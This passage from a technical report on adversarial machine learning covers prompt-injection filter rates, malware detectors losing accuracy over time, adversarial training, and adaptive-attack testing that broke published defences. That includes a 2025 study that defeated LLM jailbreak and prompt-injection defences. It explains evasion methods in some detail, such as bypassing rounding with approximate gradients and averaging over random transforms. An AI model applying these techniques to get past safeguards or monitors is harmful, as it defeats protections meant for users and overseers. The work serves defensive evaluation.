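where n is the number of attacks, m the share that the filter misses, and L the value of the data that one success exposes. An attacker can raise n by sending more messages and m by writing better ones. L depends on what the assistant can reach and send, which the developer and the customer control.

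EchoLeak complicates the argument because Copilot's fixed rules failed too. They protected only against the cases they covered, and they left gaps. But engineers can completely close a gap in a rule once they find it, while retraining a classifier on one hostile email doesn't ensure that it will catch the next. Strict limits also make Copilot less useful. If it ignores outside email, it can't help with a question about a customer's order.

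The argument for filters is that a smaller m still means fewer successful attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured how much smaller m becomes. In one test, a language model judged about 10,000 texts, some harmless and some containing indirect injections, and the researchers changed only its instructions. They also built a probe, a classifier that reads a language model's internal activity instead of its answer. The last two columns apply the paper's rates to an invented batch of 10,000 texts, 10 of them hostile.

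| Filter | Injections caught | False alarms | Hostile texts stopped | Harmless texts blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge, most lenient instructions | 11% | 1.4% | 1 | 140 |
| Judge, best usable instructions | 46.0% | 3.5% | 5 | 350 |
| Judge, strictest instructions | 93% | 18.9% | 9 | 1,888 |
| Probe | 68.2% | 3.5% | 7 | 350 |

These numbers support the reply. Even the usable judge would stop almost half of the injections, and the probe about two thirds, provided attackers did not adapt. The numbers also support the case for a second barrier. An attacker who made ten independent attempts against the strictest judge would still have a 52% chance of getting at least one through, and few offices would accept a filter that blocks almost one harmless text in five.

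Two filters built to detect injections did no better in the same study. One, from ProtectAI, kept false alarms to 4.2% but caught only 8% of indirect injections. The other, from Deepset, caught 99.8% of attacks of all types but also blocked 82.4% of harmless texts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues that developers should judge a filter by its performance at the false-alarm rate they can tolerate, because a filter with a good overall score can still block too much legitimate work.

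That rate is hard to know in advance. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested filters on the material that AI agents read, meaning language models that carry out tasks with other software. ProtectAI's filter flagged only 1.2% of ordinary emails but 30.1% of the harmless outputs that other programs returned to the agent in one set of tasks. An agent usually reads several outputs per task, and one false alarm can stop it. If a task involves three outputs and the errors are independent, the chance of a stoppage is

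1 − 0.699³ ≈ 66%,

close to the 69.1% that the study reports. Some other filters flagged fewer than 1% of the same outputs, so false alarms on this scale are avoidable, although a low rate doesn't show that a filter catches attacks.

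## Training data: what more and broader examples fix

Poor training coverage contributed to several of the failures described so far. Microsoft had apparently never trained its face login on an infrared screen, and developers of prompt-injection filters have few real injections to train on. In CWE-1039, MITRE lists inadequate training data among the ways the weakness enters a product. Whether collecting more data helps depends on what is wrong with the existing set, which may contain too few examples, lack some kinds of example altogether, or contain examples that no longer resemble what attackers send.

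Suppose one type of attack makes up a share q of the files from which a developer draws n training examples at random. The chance that the training set contains no example of it is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 1 in 100,000, this chance is about 37% with 100,000 files and about 0.005% with a million. Collecting more files from the same source is therefore a good way to cover rare attacks. But if nobody has used the attack yet, q is zero, and the chance stays at 100% however many files the developer collects.

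### Old and new malware in the same test

A training set also loses value with age. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) showed in *TESSERACT* that the usual ways of testing malware detectors had hidden this loss from researchers. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, which is close to most estimates for all Android apps. They then retested two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid. Drebin is a linear scorer that uses properties of an app's code, and MaMaDroid models the order in which parts of an app call one another.

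Researchers commonly test a detector by shuffling their files and dividing them into ten parts. They train on nine parts, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so shuffling puts relatives of most test files into the training set, including relatives that appeared later and that a real product could not have trained on.

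Pendlebury and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of malicious apps caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A perfect detector scores 1. The table shows how the scores changed with the way the apps were divided.

| Division of the apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
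| Training apps newer than test apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles how a customer uses a detector. Taking harmless and malicious apps from different periods inflates the score because the detector can learn to recognise an app's age. For example, if only the newer group uses a recent Android function, the detector can tell the groups apart by checking for that function.

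The share of malware in the test can distort the score even more. A hypothetical detector that catches 95% of malware but also blocks 45% of harmless apps would be useless on a phone. Among 1,000 apps of which 100 are malicious, it catches 95, misses 5 and raises 405 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.32. If 900 of the 1,000 are malicious, it catches 855, misses 45 and raises 45 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.95. MaMaDroid behaved much like this when Pendlebury and colleagues trained it on a set that was 90% malware. It scored 0.30 on a test with 10% malware and 0.96 on one with 90%, even though the training apps predated the test apps both times. The "up to 99%" that MaMaDroid's developers had published came from a test with 86% malware.

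Pendlebury and colleagues also scored the detectors separately for each month of 2015 and 2016. They summarised the monthly scores f₁ to f_N as the area under the curve:

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁) / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1.

A detector whose score fell steadily from 0.9 to 0.3 would have an AUT of 0.6. Drebin's was 0.58 and MaMaDroid's 0.32, while a deep network using the same features as Drebin reached 0.64. Drebin beat the network in the first few months and then fell behind. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest that linear scorers like Drebin put too much weight on a few features, which may go out of date. MaMaDroid declined fastest. Some of the drop at the end of 2016 may be due to chance, because the collection contains fewer apps from the last three months.

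### How much retraining recovers

Detectors that age are usually retrained on recent files, but someone first has to identify the malicious ones. Pendlebury and colleagues tried retraining every month with different numbers of newly labelled apps. When they labelled only some, they chose those the detector was least certain about. The last column of the table assumes that 80 apps are labelled a day, which is an estimate they cite of what an average company could do by hand.

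| Apps labelled over two years | Drebin's AUT | MaMaDroid's AUT | Days of labelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 709 (about 1%) | 0.71 | 0.46 | 9 |
| 7,189 (about 10%) | 0.80 | 0.66 | 90 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 | 900 |

Labelling a tenth of the apps gave Drebin about 91% of the improvement it got from labelling all of them. This is a strong argument for retraining, at least where malware isn't designed to evade a particular detector. Malware designed to fool one detector can cause confident errors, which would be overlooked when choosing only the apps the detector is least certain about.

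Even with every app labelled, Drebin stayed below the 0.91 it scored in the shuffled test, presumably because some of each month's malware was unlike anything from earlier months. A longer version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), also warns that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

A developer can also change the mix of examples without labelling new ones. Pendlebury and colleagues removed harmless apps from Drebin's training set, raising the share of malware from 10% to 25%. Over the two test years, misses fell from 3,851 to 2,815 but false alarms rose from 965 to 2,156, a tradeoff similar to that of moving the decision threshold.

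### Malware that antivirus products first missed

The malware in those tests is now about a decade old. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger collection of 3,238,315 files, gathered between September 2023 and December 2024. It covers three types of Windows program, Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. The training set has 2,626,000 files from the first 52 weeks, and the test set has 606,000 files from the last 12 weeks. Half the files in each set are malicious and half are harmless.

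Joyce and colleagues kept another 6,315 malicious files separate as a "challenge" set. None of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal detected these files on first submission. At least 30 days later, after vendors had had time to update their products, at least five unrelated ones detected them.

Joyce and colleagues then trained a standard classifier that combines many decision trees on the training files. At a threshold that blocked 1% of harmless files, it caught 94.48% of the malware in the ordinary test set. They also report two measures that don't depend on any one threshold. ROC AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a random malicious file as more suspicious than a random harmless one. PR AUC summarises what share of flagged files are malicious as the classifier catches more of the malware. Random guessing gives a PR AUC equal to the share of malware in the test, which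 the last column shows.

| Malicious files in the test | Number | ROC AUC | PR AUC | PR AUC by guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 0.9969 | 0.9971 | 0.50 |
| Families absent from training | 2,709 | not given | 0.8992 | 0.01 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 0.9542 | 0.5722 | 0.02 |

The fall in PR AUC from 0.9971 to 0.5722 exaggerates how much harder the challenge files are. All three tests use the same 303,000 harmless files, so malware is far rarer in the challenge test, and rarity alone lowers PR AUC. ROC AUC doesn't depend on the share of malware, and by that measure the classifier ranks a harmless file above a malicious one about 15 times as often in the challenge test. (The ratio is about nine if the ordinary score is 0.9949, which Joyce and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper.)

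The classifier had a much better PR AUC on the new families than on the challenge files, even though the new families were rarer in their test. New families were therefore less of a problem for it than whatever had hidden the challenge files from antivirus products. Age doesn't explain the difference, because the challenge files come from all 64 weeks, including those that supplied the training set. The classifier's performance on the ordinary test set had hardly declined over time, but twelve weeks is a short period, and Drebin also did best in its first months.

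More files from the same source would fill gaps in the training data slowly. Twelve families account for 34% of the malicious files in the training and test sets, while 3,124 of the 6,787 families have five files or fewer. Doubling the collection would mostly add files similar to those the classifier already handles well.

Examples from other file types did not reliably help either. For five of the six file types, a classifier trained only on that type had a higher PR AUC on the challenge files than the classifier trained on everything (0.60 against 0.52 for Linux programs, for example). Android was the exception, at 0.24 against 0.76, but that test had only 256 malicious files, and the specialised classifier still had the higher ROC AUC.

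Some of the labels may also be wrong. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as harmless if no antivirus product detected it on the later scan. Malware that was still undetected then would have been labeled harmless, and training on it would teach a classifier to let similar files through.

### Training on deliberately altered inputs

Developers can create hostile examples themselves instead of waiting for attackers to supply them. In adversarial training, they alter ordinary examples so that the classifier gets them wrong, then train it on the altered examples with the correct labels. MITRE lists adversarial training among its mitigations for CWE-1039, and in 2020 CERT/CC called it the only well-tested defence against this kind of attack.

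Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ (the weights of the model) that give the smallest average loss. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output f gets further from the correct label y. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example x with the largest loss an attacker could cause by a permitted change δ:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], where no part of δ is larger than ε.

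E stands for the average over examples. The limit ε is usually 8/255 for small colour pictures, or eight brightness steps. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a deep network, so developers approximate it with a short attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a common version, in which one training step goes as follows:

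1. Take a batch of pictures and add a small random change to each.
2. Calculate, for every colour value in a picture, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move each value two brightness steps in that direction, and pull back any value that is now more than eight steps from the original.
4. Repeat the calculation and the move until there have been ten rounds.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures.

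For example, if a value starts three steps above the original and raising it keeps increasing the loss, it moves to five, seven and then eight steps above, where the limit stops it. The model is slightly different for the next batch, so the training program has to search for new changes every time. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, ten rounds make a training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

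For a linear scorer, the worst change can be calculated without a search. As the first section showed, it shifts the score by ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), so a picture is safe only if its score clears the threshold by more than that. Adversarial training therefore favours models with small weights on weakly predictive features. Each such feature adds a little accuracy on ordinary pictures, but its weight also increases the shift available to an attacker.

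### Why robustness takes more examples

A training set that is large enough for ordinary accuracy may be too small for robustness. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple model with two classes and d features. Each feature's average is typically about 1 in size, with opposite signs in the two classes. Individual examples scatter around these averages with a standard deviation σ of about d^(1/4), ignoring constants. With 3,072 features, as in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, σ is about 7.4. A single feature then gives almost no information about the class, but all the features together separate the classes well.

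A simple way to learn a linear scorer from n examples is to reverse the signs of all the examples from one class and use the average of the whole set as the weights. A rough calculation shows what an attacker can do to it. The useful part of a new example's score adds up to about d. When n is small, the weights consist mostly of leftover noise of size σ/√n, so an attacker who may change each feature by ε can shift the score by about ε × d × σ/√n. The attack fails if this is less than d, which requires

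n > ε² × σ² = ε² × √d.

In this model, one example is enough when there is no attacker. Schmidt and colleagues prove that on the order of ε² × √d examples are enough for robustness, where d is the number of features, and that no learning method can achieve it with fewer than about that number divided by log d. For 3,072 features, √d is about 55 and log d is about 8. If ε is fixed and constants are ignored, robust learning therefore needs between 7 and 55 times as many examples as learning without an attacker.

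Real pictures don't follow such a simple pattern, so these figures are not a forecast for them. Schmidt and colleagues also found that one example is enough again if every feature is either −1 or +1, because rounding each input to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1. Handwritten digits are almost black and white, and robust models read about 90% of them correctly under attack. A rounding layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

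Schmidt and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10 suggested that having too few training examples limited a network's robustness to attack. Their adversarially trained network classified almost all the training pictures correctly even under attack, but on new pictures its accuracy fell from about 87% without an attack to 47% with one.

### How far extra pictures have raised robust accuracy

A model's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it classifies correctly under attack. Most researchers now measure it with AutoAttack, which, according to *RobustBench*, combines white-box and black-box attacks. The table shows successive results on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255.

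| Year | Robust accuracy | Training pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 47% | the original 50,000 |
| 2019 | 59.53% | extra unlabelled photographs |
| 2021 | 66.11% | generated pictures |
| 2023 | 70.69% | up to 50 million generated pictures |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 300 million generated pictures |

The 2018 result, from Schmidt and colleagues, comes from a different attack, so it isn't strictly comparable. The 2019 figure is from the software page of RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) lists the 2021 figure, and the last two are from Bartoldson and colleagues. Researchers still train on generated pictures. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), for example, describes runs with 1, 20 and 50 million of them.

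Between 2018 and 2024, the number of distinct training pictures grew about 6,000-fold and the error rate under attack fell by about half, from 53% to 26%. Larger networks and better training methods account for some of this. Bartoldson and colleagues provide better evidence that the pictures themselves matter. They trained a network less than a third as large as the 2023 model on more pictures, with the same computing budget, and it reached 71.59% accuracy under attack. Training for longer on the same pictures is no substitute. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how accuracy under attack on pictures outside the training set peaks partway through training and then falls significantly.

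The best current figure is 75.28%, for a model called MeanSparse, if that result holds up against attacks designed for the model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) identifies MeanSparse as the most robust of 98 models on this task. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, probably because that paper uses an older copy of the leaderboard.

More pictures are unlikely to take robust accuracy much further. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on data sets of many sizes and fitted the resulting loss to a formula:

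L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters in the network, D the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. A larger network reduces the first term and more pictures the second, but neither changes E. The fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting there would take some 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Their own best model took a little over 10²¹.

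Flaws in the test may partly explain the ceiling. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best model, and GPT-4 also classified them. They judged 727 of these pictures invalid, because the alteration had left no clear object or had produced something that looked like another class. If people classified all the other pictures correctly, average human accuracy would also be about 90%. This is a small study by people who knew the project, but it suggests that some of the remaining errors come from invalid pictures rather than from the model. Without those pictures, the model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

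### Attacks outside the training limit

All of these figures apply to one kind of change, in which no colour value moves by more than eight brightness steps. Another common limit caps the combined size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, at 0.5. Under that limit, an attacker can put the whole change into a single colour value and move it by half the brightness range, about 16 times as far as the first limit allows. Training on tiny changes everywhere gives a model no examples of large changes in a few places. Across ten models, *Auto-ART* (2026) measured an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between robustness under different limits of this kind.

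Developers can train against larger changes, but they lose accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports these results for one fast method on CIFAR-10:

| Largest permitted change | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 89.02% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 85.71% | 62.12% |
| 8/255 | 79.81% | 42.43% |
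| 16/255 | 58.43% | 25.89% |

A method in the same study that takes less compute, altering each training picture in a single step, kept 74.61% accuracy on ordinary pictures at 16/255 but had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The network had evidently learned to resist the crude attack used in training but not stronger ones.

Better methods lose less accuracy on ordinary pictures, but they still lose some. The robust model MeanSparse classifies 93.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. Among 41 robust models that Bunzel could compare with ordinary models of identical design, the average loss was 7.92 percentage points.

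The break-even calculation by Raff, Benaroch and Farris in the section on Proofpoint assumed that a robust model does as well under attack as on other inputs. MeanSparse does worse under attack, so it and the best ordinary model make equally many errors when the share of attacks, p, satisfies

0.995 × (1 − p) = 0.936 × (1 − p) + 0.7528 × p,

which gives p ≈ 7%. If attacks are rarer than that, the ordinary model makes fewer errors overall. A company might still prefer the robust one if a single break-in costs far more than a false alarm.

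Malware is the clearest example of how little a fixed limit on an attacker's changes covers. A limit of eight brightness steps makes sense for a picture that has to look unchanged, but a malicious file doesn't have to, so Skylight could add as much text as it liked to get past Cylance's model. A developer can train on files with added text, but the attacker can then alter something else. CERT/CC says that adversarial training makes attacks significantly harder but doesn't guarantee that a model is safe.

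A product can also try to recognise inputs that its training didn't cover. MITRE suggests checking whether inputs are statistically similar to the training and test data. Pendlebury and colleagues tested a related method, which withholds a verdict when the detector's confidence is low. It raised Drebin's AUT from 0.58 to 0.72 without any new labels, but set aside 10,283 apps, about one in seven, for manual review. The method depends on the detector's confidence being a reliable guide to whether its verdict is right. With MaMaDroid, it set aside 3,595 apps and AUT fell from 0.32 to 0.28.

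## Testing: why defences that passed later failed

A developer who has trained a classifier on altered inputs still has to find out whether it resists attack, and random test inputs can't settle that. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 3,000 inputs chosen at random. By the reasoning used for the Windows Hello volunteers, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate on such inputs is below

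1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

The test puts no upper limit on an attacker's success rate, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. In the first section's linear example, an aimed change moved the score about 55 times as far as a typical random change of the same size, so a picture can be classified correctly after each of 3,000 random changes and still be misclassified after one aimed change.

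Researchers therefore test defences with adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of the defence. Two studies of broken defences explain how to do this: *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020).

### How to run an adaptive test

The tester starts by stating what the attacker knows and may change. Athalye and colleagues would grant the attacker at least knowledge of the model's design and training method, and the ability to submit inputs. They also want claims that others can check, such as 90% accuracy against a fully informed attacker who may change each colour value by up to eight steps. They reject artificial limits on computing power, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the model more robust. This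 is reasonable when attackers have their own copy of the product, as Cylance's attackers did. But someone attacking an email filter can send only so many messages before the vendor notices, and a tester can fairly include that limit.

The tester then attacks everything between the raw input and the final decision, including any step that cleans the input and any detector that can reject it. If the tester attacks only the classifier, another component may disrupt the attack and make the defence look stronger than it is. The whole product can also have faults that the classifier alone does not. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defence so random that it misread the same unaltered picture 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, an attacker who kept resubmitting the same picture would have a better than even chance of an error within 14 tries.

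Next, the tester optimises the attack against the defence. Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the model's error responds to a slight change in each input. Some defences make the gradient useless. For example, if a product rounds its inputs, a slight change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues got around this by running the real defence forwards but calculating the gradient as if rounding left the input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to guide an attack over many rounds.

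Other defences alter each input at random, so a gradient calculated from one random version may point the wrong way for the next. Averaging over k random versions t₁(x) to tₖ(x) of the input x solves this:

average gradient = (1/k) × (∇L(t₁(x)) + … + ∇L(tₖ(x))),

where L measures the model's error and ∇ stands for its gradient. Ten versions were enough against one of the defences.

The tester must also choose the right quantity to maximise. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined had a separate detector for each class and accepted a picture only if the detector for the predicted class approved it. The developers' own attack tried to raise the scores from the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, although it needed to raise only one. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and tried each in turn, which reduced accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%.

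A failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- An attack that takes a single step works better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack.
- An attacker who may change the input without limit still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds errors that the gradient-based attack missed.
- Larger permitted changes don't make the attack more successful.

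One defence in the 2020 study reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy even when the attacker could change every colour value by up to half its range. Changes that large can turn any picture into a uniform grey, and no classifier can sort identical grey images into ten classes with 40% accuracy. The attack must have been failing for technical reasons, yet the defence's developers had cited the test as evidence of robustness.

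An attack can be weak even when none of these signs appear. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, even though some defences hide their gradients without showing the usual signs.

Finally, the tester keeps increasing the effort put into the attack until the result stops changing, and reports how much effort was used. Tramèr and colleagues did this with a defence that combines several networks. Its developers had reported 48% accuracy against an attack that used ten rounds of optimisation. Each row of the table adds to the changes in the rows above it.

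| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- |
| None | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 rounds | 20% |
| 250 rounds | 10% |
| Three attempts on each picture | 7% |
| A different type of attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| Repeated attempts with that attack | 0% |

Most of the apparent robustness disappeared without any new idea.

A report on tests with several attacks should count a picture as safe only if the classifier gets it right under all of them. Suppose one attack makes the classifier misread half the pictures and another makes it misread the other half. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but an attacker who tries both can get every picture misread. For tests of whole products, *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) says the report should also give the attacker's capabilities, the success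 rate or the conditions for reproducing the attack, and the practical harm. The paper doesn't count every model error as a successful attack, which fits the distinction between a misread road sign and a collision.

### Broken defences in 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers claimed, without mathematical proof, that all nine were robust against white-box attacks. Seven of the defences relied on hiding or disrupting the gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's developers had set. The table gives some of the results, but its rows are not comparable because the tests used different pictures and limits.

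| Defence | Accuracy first reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recoding colours in coarse steps | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the picture towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the picture | over 60% | 0% |

The original tests had failed for different reasons. A defence that randomly switches off parts of the network had been tested only against single-step attacks. For random resizing, a stronger attack had been considered but dismissed as "computationally impossible", although averaging over random versions made it possible.

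Adding the colour recoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy from about 50% to 30% under the same limit. The developers had trained the combined model against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one. The two defences that survived were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their robustness below what their developers had claimed.

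Developers responded by testing more carefully. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when they attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, they got past every one using only known techniques.

Many of the developers tested their defences with an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others stopped the attack after too few rounds or maximised the wrong quantity. In one case, the developers' version of a standard attack left out one of its operations, and the defence used the same code to decide which inputs to reject.

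Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen is not an estimate of how many published defences would fail. But they did report on every defence they had selected, and the developers of twelve accepted that the attacks worked. The thirteenth team did not reply. The attacks reduced some defences to 0% accuracy, while one version of the defence with a detector for each class still had 37%, down from 55%.

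These results suggest that the robust accuracies in the previous section may also be too high. Most of them come from AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks, which can overstate a model's robustness but not understate it. AutoAttack had been tried on four of the thirteen defences, and on two of them it only partly succeeded where Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely. The overstatement is probably smaller for models that rely on adversarial training alone, since they have no extra components to obstruct a standard attack.

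The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had found success rates near zero.

### Faulty tests in security research

The defences in these studies came mainly from research on image recognition. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) instead reviewed 30 papers from security research, on subjects such as malware detection and network intrusion, published over ten years at the four leading security conferences. It checked each paper for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every one.

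In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the problem. In 73%, the developers used information during training that a real product would not have had, such as malware that appeared only later. More than half at least partly neglected attacks on the machine learning, and more than half tested only in the laboratory. Two reviewers assessed each paper and agreed closely, but such judgements are open to dispute. Forty-nine researchers whose papers were reviewed answered a survey and, on average, agreed with 63% of the findings about their own work.

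Arp and colleagues measured the effect of one of these mistakes. Researchers often collect harmless Android apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores, because malware is easiest to find there. Arp and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Drebin's features with such a collection, then repeated the experiment with malware from Google Play instead.

| Source of the malware | Accuracy | Malware missed |
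| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese app stores | 99.4% | 3.6% |
| Google Play | 98.0% | 15.4% |

The classifier missed more than four times as much malware in the second test, but its accuracy hardly changed because ten out of eleven apps were harmless. In the first test, one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google Play, so the classifier had partly learned to tell the stores apart. An attacker could add that address to a malicious app, much as Skylight added a game's text to malware.

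### How MITRE's recommended mitigations hold up

MITRE's CWE-1039 entry recommends several ways to protect a classifier but does not rate their effectiveness. The record of broken defences gives reason to doubt that most of these methods would stop an informed attacker. Tramèr and colleagues caution that some of the techniques they defeated may still be useful in another form.

Input transformation means altering an input before the classifier sees it, for example by compressing a picture. The developers of the best-known version reported over 60% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0%, though they accept that the defence might do better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the product rebuilds the picture. CERT/CC likewise says that neither preprocessing nor hiding gradients works once the attacker knows about it. Input transformation has the strongest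 support where a product can discard what the attacker changed without losing anything it needs, as when it rounds handwritten digits to black and white.

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the class probabilities produced by the first. MITRE oddly lists it among the steps to take before data reach the model, though it changes the model's training rather than the input. Its developers used it to cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from about 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed new attacks that defeated it every time (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2017). Distillation might still stop an attacker with old tools, but it is hard to recommend for a security product.

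Pruning permanently removes the weights that matter least to a model's decisions. MITRE says it "has shown resilience" to altered inputs, but none of the five references in MITRE's entry is a study of pruning. Two superficially similar defences failed, but neither is a direct test of pruning, because both removed signals rather than weights. One randomly switched off parts of the network for each input, and the other kept only the strongest signals in each layer. The second reportedly had 50% accuracy under attack when combined with adversarial training, until Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16%.

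A linear scorer shows why pruning could help a little. The most an attacker can shift the score is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. Pruning reduces that sum, but only slightly, because it removes the smallest weights. Suppose a scorer has 3,072 weights with a mean absolute value of 0.01, and the smaller half have a mean of 0.002. Removing that half reduces the sum from 30.7 to 27.6, so the attacker's maximum shift falls by 10%.

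Ensembles combine several models in the hope that an attacker can't fool them all. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak defences and found them not significantly harder to beat than the individual defences. Inputs designed to get past one detector often got past others too. Tramèr and colleagues broke three later ensembles, whose developers had deliberately made the models differ. The accuracy of one fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. The case for ensembles is strongest when their parts examine different evidence, as in Windows Hello with both its infrared and colour cameras.

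Uncertainty checks send an input to a person or a backup system when the model's confidence is unusually high or low. One such defence added random noise to each picture and measured how the model's scores changed. It could detect existing attacks because they left a picture either so close to the boundary between classes that noise changed the answer, or so far past it that the model was abnormally confident. The developers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. Their final attack fooled the model every time, and the check never detected it.

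A check like this still catches attackers who don't know about it, and the human reviewers of the phishing-page detector in the first section found real attacks. The check may also work better when developers train the detector itself on altered inputs. The defence that kept 37% accuracy was trained that way, although Tramèr and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training did better.

MITRE also recommends adversarial training, the only method here that has repeatedly withstood adaptive attacks, though only attacks that stay within the limits used in training. It advises revealing less of the model's output, which slows attacks, as the Proofpoint case showed. But Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only the final label can match gradient-based ones if they run for long enough.

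Most of this evidence concerns attackers who know everything about the model, but many real attackers know less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) says it is an open question whether defences that fail against a fully informed attacker still work against a weaker one who adapts to them. Testing against the weaker, adaptive attacker is more relevant for a company that runs its classifier on its own servers.

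### A guarantee for small changes

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, so nobody has to judge them by whether particular attacks fail. The best known is randomised smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) applied to large photographs. The defence makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change by an attacker hardly affects the outcome, because adding noise to the original and to the altered input produces nearly the same collection of pictures.

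Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the share of noisy copies that receive the most common label, and pB the share that receive the runner-up. No change smaller than the following radius can alter the answer:

radius = (s/2) × (inverse normal of pA − inverse normal of pB).

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared parts, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The inverse normal of a share is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. It is 2.33 for 0.99 and −2.33 for 0.01. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

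radius = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

The formula comes from working out the worst possible classifier. With only two classes, the worst one consistent with the observed shares has a flat boundary, and the attacker pushes the input straight towards it. A push of size d reduces the winning share from pA to the share of a bell curve that lies below

inverse normal of pA − d/s.

In the example, a push of 0.5 reduces the winning share from 99% to about 91%, and a push of 1 reduces it to about 63%. At 1.16 it reaches 50%, and the answer can change. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these shares alone.

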